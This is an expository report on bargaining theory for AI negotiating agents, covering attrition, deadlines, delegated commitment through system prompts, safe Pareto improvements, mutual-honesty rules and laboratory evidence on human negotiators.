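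A fixed computing bill can't reveal a hidden limit as a shrinking gain can. In the earlier example, waiting raised the price from 90 to 94 for both sellers, whose costs were 80 and 88. Both would wait if the computing time cost them 3 each, and neither would if it cost 5. Ausubel and colleagues describe a model by Perry in which waiting has only a fixed cost per round, and a sale happens in the first round or never. If the seller's agent has the lower cost per round and moves first, it names the best price for the seller, and the buyer's agent accepts it or leaves. In the printer market, this yields an average surplus of about 7.5 per meeting when computing costs are tiny.

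Perry's agents may offer any price. If two agents are locked into demands of 92 and 88, they face another form of the war of attrition. Suppose each round costs each side 0.01 in computing time. An agent gains the gap of 4 if the other concedes, so it stays willing to wait if the other concedes with a probability of 0.0025 per round (0.0025 × 4 = 0.01). If both concede at that rate, they exchange about 200 rounds of messages on average and spend 4 on computing between them, the same loss as before. Halving the cost of a message would double the average number of messages.

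A deadline can reduce this waste. Suppose waiting is free until a final round, in which both agents simultaneously decide whether to insist or concede. If both concede, they split the surplus equally, and if both insist, there is no deal. With demands of 95 and 85, each insists half the time in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, so a quarter of the deals fail, whereas the war of attrition destroyed half the surplus. With demands of 92 and 88, the loss is 20 per cent in the war of attrition and 4 per cent with the deadline. The agents make no concessions before the final round, so a transcript would show a long stalemate that ends suddenly, with or without a deal.

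Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, find that the best length for a negotiation deadline depends on how the two sides respond to it. In their model, costly delay makes the sides reveal more information. Extending the deadline hurts both sides if it leads them to stop conceding for a while and resume just before the end, but helps if it leads to a deadlock in which concessions stop permanently. When the initial conflict is moderate, the best deadline is finite but not immediate.

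These results assume that both sides know when time runs out. If deadlines are private, an agent that concedes early may suggest that its deadline is close, so both sides have a reason to stay silent. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) studies a negotiation in which one side loses track of time and only the other knows when the last round has come. The informed side keeps making the offer it prefers until the last round, when it may concede. The confused side sometimes refuses in the hope of a better offer later, and this willingness to refuse gives it bargaining power. An AI agent that miscounts the remaining rounds could delay a deal in the same way without intending to bluff.

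## Theory of delegation: choosing a tough agent and risking no deal

The agent selling the printer was bluffing when it claimed that it couldn't go below 95, because its principal would have taken 80. But the principal could make the claim true by giving the agent no authority to accept less than 95. The agent would then have to refuse an offer of 90, even though 90 would suit both principals.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. A buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 can't easily persuade the seller that it is worth only $16,000. But if the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000, any higher price would cost the buyer more than the house is worth, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent can serve the same purpose. If a board of directors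 has authorised the agent to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more" and can't meet again for months, the seller gains nothing by arguing.

The tactic works even on a seller who knows exactly what the house is worth to the buyer, so it isn't necessarily a bluff. An agent that says its instructions don't let it go below 95 is telling the truth, and it misleads only someone who assumes 95 is the principal's own limit. So a rule against misstating reservation prices would still allow much of this tactic.

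The tactic works only if the instructions are hard to change and the other side can see that they are. Schelling notes that even the bet could be undone. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing.

### When both sides commit

If commitments are absolute and each side knows the other's reservation price, the first side to commit wins. But if the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, so there is no sale. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a similar accident. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and each learns too late that the other has done the same.

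Vincent Crawford published a formal model of such accidents in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates it in a simpler form. The two sides announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns privately how much it would lose by backing down. The loss is either zero, or more than the whole surplus, in which case the side won't concede.

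Suppose the printer's buyer and seller each have a 20 per cent chance of being unable to back down. If both announce a price of 90, each gains 10. Now suppose the seller announces 93 while the buyer still announces 90. If only one side backs down, they trade at the other's price, and if both do, they trade at 91.50. A buyer that can back down expects to gain 8.2 by doing so and 8 by holding out, so it backs down. A seller that can back down does so too. Averaged over all cases, the seller gains 11.04, more than the 10 from announcing 90. In 4 per cent of cases neither side can back down and the sale fails.

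The buyer has the same incentive to announce less than 90. Dutta shows that if the chance of being unable to back down is below one half, every equilibrium includes some risk of impasse. Above one half, moderate demands can be stable, but another equilibrium always exists in which the sides make incompatible demands and reach no deal whenever neither can back down. If each side is unable to back down 90 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of negotiations in that equilibrium fail.

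These results assume that backing down carries either no penalty or a ruinous one. In another version of Dutta's model, the penalty can take any value in between, and both sides learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. A greedy demand then has a further drawback because, as in Abreu and Gul's model, it gives the opponent less reason to concede. If both sides face the same uncertain penalty, this drawback removes the risk of impasse completely.

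People who can commit may also demand less than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided 12 euros, with one person proposing a division and the other accepting or refusing it. When the responder, or both people, could first commit to a minimum share, most committed to roughly half. In late rounds these pairs realised almost all of the available gains, while pairs that could not commit still lost a significant part. The participants seem to have cared about fairness, but an agent told to maximise its principal's gain might not.

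### A soft agent or a tough one

A principal that chooses an agent faces a similar gamble. Suppose two agents are negotiating over a surplus of 10. Two soft agents split it evenly, while a tough agent facing a soft one gets 7 and leaves 3. Two tough agents reach no deal, so both principals get nothing.

Against a soft agent, a tough one earns 7 instead of 5. Against a tough agent, a soft one earns 3 instead of nothing. It would therefore be stable for one principal to choose a tough agent and the other a soft one, and no surplus would be lost, but each would rather be the one with the tough agent. If nothing settles who that is, each may choose unpredictably. Let *p* be the chance that a principal picks a tough agent. The other principal is indifferent between its two options when

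5(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 7(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.4. Two tough agents then meet in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of negotiations, and those fail. Each principal expects to gain 4.2, compared with 5 if both had chosen soft agents.

Two tough agents might sometimes reach a deal. Suppose they fail with probability *q* and otherwise split the surplus evenly, so each side expects 5(1 − *q*). If *q* is below 0.4, this is more than the 3 a soft agent would get. Each side then does best by choosing a tough agent, whatever the other side does, even though each expects less than 5 when both do so.

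| Chance that two tough agents fail (*q*) | Principals that choose a tough agent | Negotiations that fail | Expected gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 80% | 32% | 3.4 |
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 100% | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |

Both principals do worst when *q* is 0.4, where both still choose tough agents and each expects a payoff of only 3. Above 0.4, a more dangerous standoff leaves both better off, because the risk leads some principals to choose soft agents.

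In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each side can choose any level of toughness, and being tougher always raises the risk of a breakdown. In the only equilibrium, the two sides split the surplus equally, unless one is more risk-averse, in which case it gets less.

### Mandates that the other side can't see

The board's order in Schelling's example influences the seller only because the seller knows about it. Suppose the printer's buyer has decided to offer at most 90. A seller whose agent may go down to 80 makes the sale and gains 10. If the seller has instead secretly forbidden its agent to go below 95, it loses the sale and gains nothing, because the buyer chose its offer without knowing about that limit.

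Contracts between principals and their agents are far more powerful when both sides can see them. In *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991), such visibility means that any outcome on the Pareto frontier can become the only equilibrium. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) shows that delegation can sometimes help even when the other side can't observe it. Whether it does depends on whether the agent is given instructions or incentives, whether the game can repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

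The printer sale suggests why the last two conditions matter. A buyer's agent that expects sellers' agents to refuse anything below 95 may open with 95. A secret order to refuse less then does the seller no harm, because the buyer never tests it. But a seller that never gave the order would also get 95, so in a single sale it has no reason to give one. If the two trade every month, the buyer can test the seller with an offer of 90 and learn from a refusal. And if the buyer might discover the seller's instructions, the seller has a reason to give real ones.

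A mandate that the principal can secretly revise is also weak. The seller can show the buyer a mandate not to sell below 95, but if the buyer offers 85, the seller would rather change the mandate and gain 5 than lose the sale. A buyer that expects this has no reason to take the mandate seriously.

System prompts have both weaknesses, since they are private and a principal can edit one in seconds. An agent can quote its prompt in a message, but the quotation is cheap talk because the other side can't tell whether it is accurate or current. Showing the whole prompt could also breach the duty of confidentiality that Liu describes.

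A tough prompt can still cause an impasse. If the seller's prompt forbids prices below 95 and the buyer's forbids prices above 85, the negotiation fails, just as it would if each side had sent an incompatible final offer before seeing the other's. The principals bear the risk of commitment but get little of its benefit, unless their agents hold out long enough to show that they are tough, perhaps because they were instructed to be patient.

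A marketplace could make mandates visible by running both agents, freezing their prompts and showing each principal the other's. Whether this prevents impasse depends on timing. A principal that sees a tough mandate before choosing its own will choose a soft agent and take 3. If each principal has to fix its mandate before seeing the other's, they face the same gamble as before, which fails 16 per cent of the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes a similar trade-off for AIs that can inspect each other's code. Inspection may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, but it also lets the AIs verify cooperative ones.

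### Fair mandates that still block a sale

Two mandates can be incompatible even if neither principal asks for much. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that have different information about what a product is worth to the buyer. Each follows a rule for sharing that value, and the principals can't freely override the rules once the agents have their information.

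Suppose both rules leave the buyer 10 per cent of the printer's value. The buyer's agent estimates that value at 100, so it will pay at most 90. The seller's agent estimates it at 105 and asks 94.50. The sale fails, although the seller would accept 80 and neither agent has bluffed. In general, if the seller's rule leaves the buyer a share *η* of the seller's estimate *m*<sub>S</sub>, and the buyer's rule requires a share *σ* of its own estimate *m*<sub>B</sub>, they trade only if

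(1 − *η*)*m*<sub>S</sub> ≤ (1 − *σ*)*m*<sub>B</sub>.

If the two shares are equal, the sale fails whenever the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule doesn't prevent this, because the sale fails even when the agent follows the rule. Evidence about the data behind the seller's estimate might help, since it could lead the buyer's agent to raise its own estimate.

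Proving what rule an agent follows is more useful when the principals' distrust has made their mandates strict. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a product is worth either 1 or 3 to the buyer, with a 30 per cent chance of 3. If the seller can't prove its agent's rule, it lets the agent charge whatever brings in the most, and the buyer's principal demands 25 per cent of the estimated value. If the seller can prove the rule, it restrains its agent, and the buyer demands only 5 per cent. The seller's expected payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before the cost of the proof. The example assumes that restraint benefits the seller in later sales, and that without proof the seller gets only a fifth of those benefits.

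### Keeping the mandates and removing the damage

In the tough-agent example, a principal that expects to be the one with the tough agent, and so to get 7, will refuse to split the surplus evenly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, make this objection to agreements on a fixed division. They add that each side has a reason to claim it expects to win, whatever it believes.

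A safe Pareto improvement avoids the disagreement by changing the agents' instructions so that every principal does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert with an army or let the other country have it. If both demand it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

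The countries forbid their commissions to raise armies, so each commission can only choose whether to send its leader to demand the desert. Both commissions must also treat the outcome where both leaders demand it as worth −3, although without armies it is worth 1 to each country. The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have started a war, the countries now get 1 each, and every other outcome is worth the same to the countries as before.

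Oesterheld and Conitzer make several assumptions:

- The instructions are public and binding, and each country's new instructions apply only if the other adopts its own.
- The commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play.
- The commissions play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

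Private prompts violate the first assumption. The third assumption may also fail for language models, which might react to the word "war" as well as to the number −3.

The same idea applies to the tough agents. Suppose the agents themselves decide whether to be tough, and each chooses to be tough 40 per cent of the time. The principals arrange for the printer to be sold anyway if both agents hold out, with each side getting 5, but they instruct the agents to treat a standoff as worth nothing. If the agents behave as before, each principal's expected gain rises from 4.2 to 5.

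Replacing failed outcomes with better ones may change how agents behave if the principals can adjust their toughness. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that make this replacement when both programs allow it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version that leaves each side with at least what it would have got by conceding, which is 3 in the tough-agent example. Suppose a standoff gives each side exactly 3. A tough agent then never does worse than a soft one, and if both principals always choose tough agents, each gets 3, less than the 4.2 they could expect when a standoff left them with nothing.

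The agenda calls this problem moral hazard. One remedy it discusses is requiring each side to make the same demands it would have made if the other had not joined the arrangement. Compliance is hard to verify because it depends on what an agent would have done in a negotiation that never took place.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider the gains from avoiding standoffs. In the tough-agent example, an outsider could pay each principal 0.8 in advance. If both agents then hold out, the sale still goes ahead, but the outsider receives the whole surplus of 10. That happens 16 per cent of the time, so the contract is worth 1.6 to the outsider, which is what it paid. Each principal keeps the 0.8 whatever happens, so its expected gain rises to 5. The principals still lose as much from a standoff as before, so they have no new reason to choose tough agents.

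The two principals couldn't achieve this alone, because three of the four combinations of agents already share out the full 10, and improving only the fourth would make toughness more attractive. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that with an outsider, a safe Pareto improvement exists in almost any game where the total gain isn't fixed. In practice, though, the outsider would have to guard against collusion. Once the principals have the money, they could secretly agree to use soft agents every time and keep 5.8 each, leaving the outsider with a loss of 1.6.

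## Theory of choosing the rules: whether both principals would want mutual honesty

In the printer market, each principal gains an average of 4.22 per meeting when both agents bluff and 5 when both are honest. Two principals who know this might agree to a mutual honesty regime, an enforced rule that neither agent may misstate its principal's limit or priorities. But these are averages, and a principal who already knows what the printer is worth to them may do better without the rule.

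### Three times to judge a rule

Economists judge a rule at three stages. Ex ante, neither side has learned its type, so each looks at its average gain over all the types it might turn out to have. At the interim stage, each knows its own type but not the other's. Ex post, both sides know both types. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six standards of efficiency, two for each stage, one that allows for the incentive to lie and one that ignores it. A rule meets a standard if no available alternative would make someone better off at that stage and nobody worse off. Under the standards that allow for lying, only incentive-compatible rules count as available.

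Which rule looks best can depend on the stage at which it is chosen. In an example from Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, an object is equally likely to be worth 0 or 80 to its seller, and equally likely to be worth 100 or 20 to the buyer. These figures are ten times those in Jackson and Sonnenschein's sale. A seller with a value of 0 and a buyer with a value of 100 are eager to trade, and the other two types are reluctant. Under one incentive-compatible plan, an eager side and a reluctant side trade five times in six, at a price that leaves the reluctant side with no gain. Under another, they trade half the time, and the reluctant side takes the whole gain. Under both plans, two eager sides always trade at 50.

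The first plan is worth 16.67 on average to each side and the second is worth 15, so both sides would choose the first ex ante. A seller that knows it is reluctant would choose the second, which gives it 5 instead of nothing. No incentive-compatible plan is better for every type than either of these, so both are interim efficient.

Holmstrom and Myerson set aside the ex post standard that accounts for lying, arguing that nobody can lie once all the information is public. In *Robust Efficient Decision Rules*, Čopič (2017) objects that an outcome no equilibrium can produce isn't a real alternative. For the printer, the dispute is about enforcement, since the full surplus can be reached only if someone can check the principals' limits.

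### Who would rather keep bluffing

The following comparison is this report's own calculation. It assumes that values and costs lie between 0 and 1, that honest agents split the surplus evenly, and that bluffing agents follow the smooth bidding rules. An honest buyer with value *v* trades with every seller whose cost is below *v* and keeps half the difference, so its expected gain is *v*²/4. When both sides bluff, a buyer with a value above 1/4 trades only with sellers whose costs are below *v* − 1/4, and its expected gain is (*v* − 1/4)²/2.

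The two gains are equal when *v* is about 0.854. Buyers with higher values and sellers with costs below about 0.146 prefer bluffing. At least one side prefers bluffing in about 27 per cent of all pairs (1 − 0.854²).

In the printer market, these are buyers who value the printer above 111.2 and sellers with costs below 68.8. When both sides are honest, a buyer with a value of 120 always gets the printer, at an average price of 105. When both sides bluff, it fails to buy from the quarter of sellers with costs above 105, but pays the others only 97.50 on average. Bluffing hides how much it values the printer, and it gains more from the lower price than it loses from the failed deals.

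| Buyer's value | Both bluff | Honesty, even split | Honesty, adjusted split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 80 | 0.21 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 5.21 | 6.67 | 6.15 |
| 111.2 | 10.93 | 10.93 | 11.87 |
| 120 | 16.88 | 15.00 | 17.81 |
| Average over all buyers | 4.22 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The last column shows that eager buyers object to the even split, not to honesty. Under the adjusted split, a deal with a surplus of at least 15 closes at the price the bluffing agents would have reached. Deals with a smaller surplus, which bluffing would have prevented, close at the halfway price. No buyer or seller does worse than under bluffing, and almost all do better.

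This solution needs strict enforcement. A seller with a cost of 105 that meets a buyer with a value of 120 must sell at 105 and gains nothing, but if it could claim a cost of 106, the price would jump to 113. Serrano and Vohra (2005) write in *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games* that such temptations stop mattering when all private information eventually becomes public and contracts can impose prohibitive penalties on anyone who misreported it.

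### An efficient rule that both sides reject

Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which two sides, once they know their types, may unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule. A delivery contract modelled on their example, with illustrative scores, shows how. Each side has two equally likely types.

| Type | Standard delivery | Fast delivery | Express delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 10 | 5 | 0 |
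| Rushed customer | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Supplier with spare capacity | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Fully booked supplier | 10 | 5 | −40 |

Under the best incentive-compatible rule, a supplier that reports spare capacity gives ordinary customers standard delivery and rushed customers express delivery. If the supplier reports that it is fully booked, every customer gets fast delivery. This is wasteful when the customer is ordinary, because both sides would prefer standard delivery. But if the rule let fully booked suppliers give ordinary customers standard delivery, suppliers with spare capacity would claim to be fully booked to avoid ever having to deliver by express.

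Once the customer learns that its order is ordinary, it can propose dropping the rule and using standard delivery. Both types of supplier will agree because they like standard delivery best. Only rushed customers then still want the rule, so a supplier with spare capacity that faces one will claim to be fully booked. Express delivery disappears, and the average joint score falls from 25 to 22.5, with rushed customers bearing the loss.

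Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can resist such unanimous rejection, and they show that efficient durable rules exist. The rule that blocks every printer deal with a surplus below 15 faces a similar problem once both sides know the buyer's value and the seller's cost. If these are 100 and 90, both sides would want to set the rule aside. Under enforced honesty, that deal goes through, so the two sides have no lost surplus to recover by changing the rule together, but enforced honesty is more vulnerable to an objection from one side.

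### What an objection gives away

Suppose the principals vote on the honesty rule after learning their own types, and the rule needs both votes. Only an eager buyer has a reason to vote against the rule, so the seller can infer from a "no" vote that the buyer is eager.

Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, study votes on whether to adopt a proposed rule. If one side vetoes the rule, the other forms a belief about which types would do so. The veto is credible if, given that belief, those types are exactly the ones that gain from vetoing, and a credible veto can defeat the rule.

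The same test applies to the printer market. If the buyer vetoes honesty, the seller concludes that the buyer's value is at least 111.2. The agents then return to sealed bids. Buyers with values that high bid at least 99.1, so a seller that would have asked less can raise its ask to 99.1 without losing a sale. In the resulting equilibrium, a buyer with a value of 120 gains 13.2, which is less than the 16.9 it had hoped for and the 15 it would have gained under honesty.

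The veto could benefit the buyer only if the seller drew a milder conclusion from it, for instance that the buyer's value could be anything above 95. But buyers with values just above 95 would not veto, so that belief would be wrong. In this equilibrium, both sides would vote for honesty in every pair, including the 27 per cent in which one of them would privately prefer mutual bluffing. The sealed-bid game has other equilibria, and the result of the vote might differ if the agents expected one of those.

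A veto can also help the side that casts it. Cramton and Palfrey describe two firms that could form a cartel, each knowing only its own costs. If a veto revealed nothing, every firm would gain by joining. But low-cost firms gain the least, so a veto signals low costs. The rival then expects strong competition and cuts its own output, which makes the veto profitable. If costs range from 0 to 1, firms with costs below about 0.44 veto the cartel.

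Celik and Peters (2011), in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism*, give an example of an outcome that the two sides can reach only if some types reject the proposed rule, because the rejection conveys information that changes later play.

A secret ballot wouldn't protect an eager buyer here, because a seller that voted yes and sees the rule fail knows who voted no. In a marketplace with thousands of members, a single vote would reveal almost nothing, so eager principals could safely oppose the rule. But if members could opt out of honesty for individual deals, opting out would itself signal eagerness.

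### Agreeing before there is anything to hide

The simplest way to avoid these signals is to agree on the rule early. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, compares people who commit to a rule before learning their private information with people who commit afterwards. There is reason to expect the early group to reach an incentive-efficient result. The late group may face further limits because bargaining over the rule reveals information, but Crawford shows that at least one procedure for choosing rules removes this disadvantage.

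Two companies could write mutual honesty into a supply contract before either knows what it will need next spring. Members of a marketplace could accept it when they join. The commitment has to hold after a principal learns that it is eager, and when both sides want to change the contract. Cramton and Palfrey suggest a clause requiring both sides to pay a third party a large sum if they renegotiate. They admit that the third party might waive the payment for a small fee, the same weakness that Schelling saw in the house buyer's bet.

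### When silence counts as an answer

In principle, a rule against misstatement lets an agent keep its limit private. But once the rule makes every statement believable, the other side can draw conclusions from an agent's silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 how such inferences can force everyone to disclose.

Suppose a printer buyer's value is known to be 120, and the price is halfway between 120 and whatever the buyer thinks the seller's cost is. If the buyer assumes that silent sellers have an average cost of 90, it pays them 105. A seller with a cost of 100 does better by disclosing it and getting 110, and so does every other seller with a cost above 90. Silent sellers now have costs between 60 and 90, with an average of 75, so the buyer pays them only 97.50. A seller with a cost of 80 then discloses it and gets 100. This repeats until the buyer takes silence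 to mean a cost of 60, the lowest possible. Buyers face the same pressure to disclose, because a buyer that says nothing looks as if it would pay 120.

A principal that accepted the honesty rule because it allowed silence could therefore end up disclosing its limit anyway. The argument breaks down in several situations:

- **Proof is expensive.** If it costs a seller 3 to have its limit certified, sellers with costs below 72 stay silent.
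- **Some agents have nothing to disclose.** If a quarter of sellers' agents do not know their principals' limits, and the buyer can't tell which, the silent group includes some high-cost sellers. Sellers with costs below 80 can then hide among them.
- **The other side doesn't draw the conclusion.** A buyer's agent that treats silent sellers as average will keep paying them 105.

Principals could try to create the second situation by not telling their agents the limit. But if only eager principals did this, the other side would learn to treat an uninformed agent as a sign of eagerness. An uninformed agent also wouldn't know when to walk away. A stricter rule could forbid all statements about limits. The other side could then infer nothing from an agent's silence, but the agents would have to bargain through offers, which can also be bluffs.

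### What the case for honesty depends on

Honesty's higher average gain, 5 against 4.22 when both sides bluff, is a good guide for a principal that expects many deals with varied values, but not for one that is nearly always eager. Suppose a company's values always lie between 105 and 120, but sellers can't distinguish it from other buyers. It expects 11.9 per meeting when both sides bluff and 11.6 under honesty with an even split, so it does better with bluffing however many deals it makes. A company that sometimes buys and sometimes sells has a further reason to accept a common rule, because a split that favours one role will not always work against it.

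To want mutual honesty, a principal must also expect the other side to bluff about as well as it does. A lone bluffer in the printer market averages 6.67, more than the 5 it would get under mutual honesty. If a principal thinks there is more than a 32 per cent chance that the other agent would be honest without a rule, and its own agent would know when it was, the principal expects to do better by refusing the rule. If both principals believe this about each other, both will reject a rule that would have helped them, since they can't both be the lone bluffer.

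In Myerson's example, whether both sides would want enforced honesty depends on which equilibrium they would play without it. A mediator always splits the difference between the reported values, and nobody enforces honesty. In one equilibrium, each eager side lies 60 per cent of the time. An eager side then expects 18 and a reluctant one 2, whereas enforced honesty would give them 30 and 5, so every type would welcome enforcement. In another equilibrium, the seller always claims to be reluctant and the buyer gives in. The seller then averages 25 but would average only 17.50 under enforced honesty, so it would oppose the rule even before learning its type.

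Honest agents still need a way to divide the surplus they have revealed. A war of attrition in which each side insists on 60 per cent destroys a fifth of the surplus on average, more than mutual bluffing does in the sealed-bid game. If a rule makes agents truthful but leaves them free to hold out, the principals could therefore lose more surplus than they did when both agents bluffed. For this reason, the figures for honesty are based on a rule that also fixes the split.

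Disclosing its limit can also hurt a principal in later deals. Even if a neutral program calculated the halfway price and deleted both limits, each side could work out the other's limit from the price. A seller with a cost of 80 that receives 90 can infer that the buyer's value was 100. If the buyer returns for an identical printer and the seller can insist on a final price, the seller can ask for almost 100. The buyer then loses nearly 10 compared with an even split, about as much as an average principal gains from honesty in 13 meetings. A seller can also decode the smooth bidding rules to learn the buyer's value, so the leak counts against honesty only to the extent that real bluffs are harder to decode.

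All of this assumes that the honesty rule is enforced. In the printer market, a seller with a cost of 60 that faces an honest buyer expects 15 if it is also honest and 20 if it bluffs. If an auditor catches one bluff in ten, the fine must be at least 50 to cancel the gain from bluffing. The auditor also needs to know the principal's real limit, which may be less strict than the one in the agent's system prompt. A rival dealer's written offer of 88 is fairly easy to check, but a printer's value to the office that uses it is much harder to establish.

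Software might help where limits can be proved. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* analyses players that can make their actions and disclosures depend on the others' commitments. They reveal their information if everyone follows the agreed plan. If one player deviates, the others punish it without revealing anything to it. Such players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each type of player at least what it could secure alone, including outcomes that waste no surplus. Negotiating agents could use this method to disclose their limits only to agents that do the same, but they would still need a way to show that the limits are genuine.

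## Laboratory experiments with human negotiators

An auditor who enforces honesty has to know each principal's real limit. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the limits because they assign them. The experimenter tells one participant that an imaginary good is worth 80 to them and another that it costs them 30 to supply, then pays both according to the price they agree on.

The bargainers in the models care only about their own gain and never miscalculate. Real people make mistakes, which tends to lose deals, but many also dislike lying, which tends to save deals. Which effect is stronger seems to depend largely on whether the negotiators can talk to each other.

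### Sealed bids without conversation

Most experiments on price bargaining use the sealed-bid game. In *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants made offers similar to those given by the smooth bidding rules. *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018) cites three later experiments with the same result.

People can behave this way without working out an equilibrium. In the printer market, a seller who thinks that every bid between 60 and 120 is equally likely does best to ask 40 plus two thirds of the cost. A seller who expects buyers to reason that way asks 33.33 plus two thirds of the cost. If a quarter of sellers are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the average ask is 35 plus two thirds of the cost, which is the equilibrium rule. Possajennikov and Saran point out that such a mixture would look like equilibrium play even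 though no individual follows the equilibrium rule.

Sopher and Sopher (2012), in *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information*, found less bluffing than the equilibrium predicts. Eighteen people played 49 rounds, with partners randomly reassigned each round and values and costs between 0 and 100. On average, a buyer with a value of 80 bid about 68 instead of the equilibrium bid of 62, and a seller with a cost of 30 asked for about 38 instead of 45.

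Yet these pairs captured only 73 per cent of the available surplus, below the 84 per cent the smooth rules would give. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because pairs that followed the average offers exactly would have captured about 93 per cent. Sopher and Sopher call their paper preliminary and ran only one session per condition, so small differences between their percentages mean little.

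Possajennikov and Saran chose a market in which purely self-interested bargainers could, in theory, capture all the gains from trade. The seller's cost was equally likely to be 10 or 70, and the buyer's value was equally likely to be 30 or 90. If low-cost sellers and low-value buyers name 30, and high-cost sellers and high-value buyers name 70, every worthwhile deal closes and nobody can gain by naming another price.

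Of the 272 students in the main experiment, 170 played in this market and 102 played a second version with slightly different figures. The 170 didn't settle on those prices. Among them, 85 per cent of pairs traded when the surplus was 80. When it was 20, the share fell to 55 per cent if both figures were high and 44 per cent if both were low. If each combination comes up equally often, the students captured about 73 per cent of the surplus.

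One reason may be that a buyer with a value of 30 gains nothing by paying 30, and so is tempted to bid less. But people still missed many of the smaller deals in the second version, where the prices could leave everyone a profit.

Bluffing also seems to be partly a habit. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people kept shading their bids even when telling the truth was strictly the best strategy. A rule that makes honesty profitable might therefore not make people honest right away, whereas a program could be honest from the first round.

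### Talking before the bids

Negotiators do much better when they can communicate before making offers. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003) compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication before a round of simultaneous offers. Pairs that could communicate captured 98 per cent of the surplus. McGinn and colleagues attribute this to disclosure and reciprocity, in which people reveal something about their limits and their partners do the same.

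*How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* adds that the gain was largest when people met in person, and that it came from pairs agreeing on a single price that reflected both valuations. If the printer is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 90, the sale fails under the smooth bidding rules but goes through if they first agree on 95 and both write down that price.

Negotiators can bluff moderately and still agree on a price. The buyer could claim a limit of 97 and the seller a limit of 93, and they would still settle on 95. But a buyer who claimed a limit of 92 might lose the deal.

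Possajennikov and Saran saw both outcomes. They ran two further sessions of 16 people each, in which buyers and sellers talked in person for three minutes before returning to separate rooms to bid. These pairs captured 88 per cent of the surplus. The draws favoured large surpluses by chance, and with even draws the same trading rates would have given about 86 per cent.

Some pairs told each other their true figures, and others agreed on a price. But a minority misstated their costs or values, and some of their negotiations failed even though a worthwhile deal existed. When the surplus was 20, between a fifth and two fifths of pairs still failed to trade. This is fairly direct evidence that bluffs about reservation prices destroy surplus even when people have every opportunity to reach a deal.

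Typed conversation between strangers was less effective in Sopher and Sopher's study. Participants who chatted before learning their values captured 81 per cent, but those who chatted afterwards captured 70 per cent, slightly less than the group that couldn't communicate. People who don't yet know their values can only discuss how they intend to bid, but once they know them, they have something to hide. McGinn and colleagues found that written messages can work, so text itself is probably not the obstacle.

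### Why people do better than self-interest allows

Talk shouldn't lift purely self-interested people above the 84 per cent ceiling, so the 98 per cent suggests that at least some participants weren't acting purely out of self-interest.

A few honest negotiators may be enough to make the others bluff less. Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* adds to the theory a small share of negotiators who always reveal their true valuations and say they are keen to trade. Self-interested negotiators use the conversation to signal a tougher position, but those who signal too much toughness may lose the chance to trade with an honest partner at a very good price. They therefore moderate their claims, even when the partner turns out to be self-interested too.

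*The aversion to lying* (Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2009) gives evidence that people have scruples about lying. In the experiment, sellers had private information about their own skill. Some could write freely to the buyer, some chose between ready-made promises of different strength, and some couldn't communicate. Sellers were more reluctant to lie when the lie was bigger or the promise was stronger. This fits Kartik's model, in which the cost of lying grows with the size of the lie. Free writing led to the fewest lies and the most efficient outcomes.

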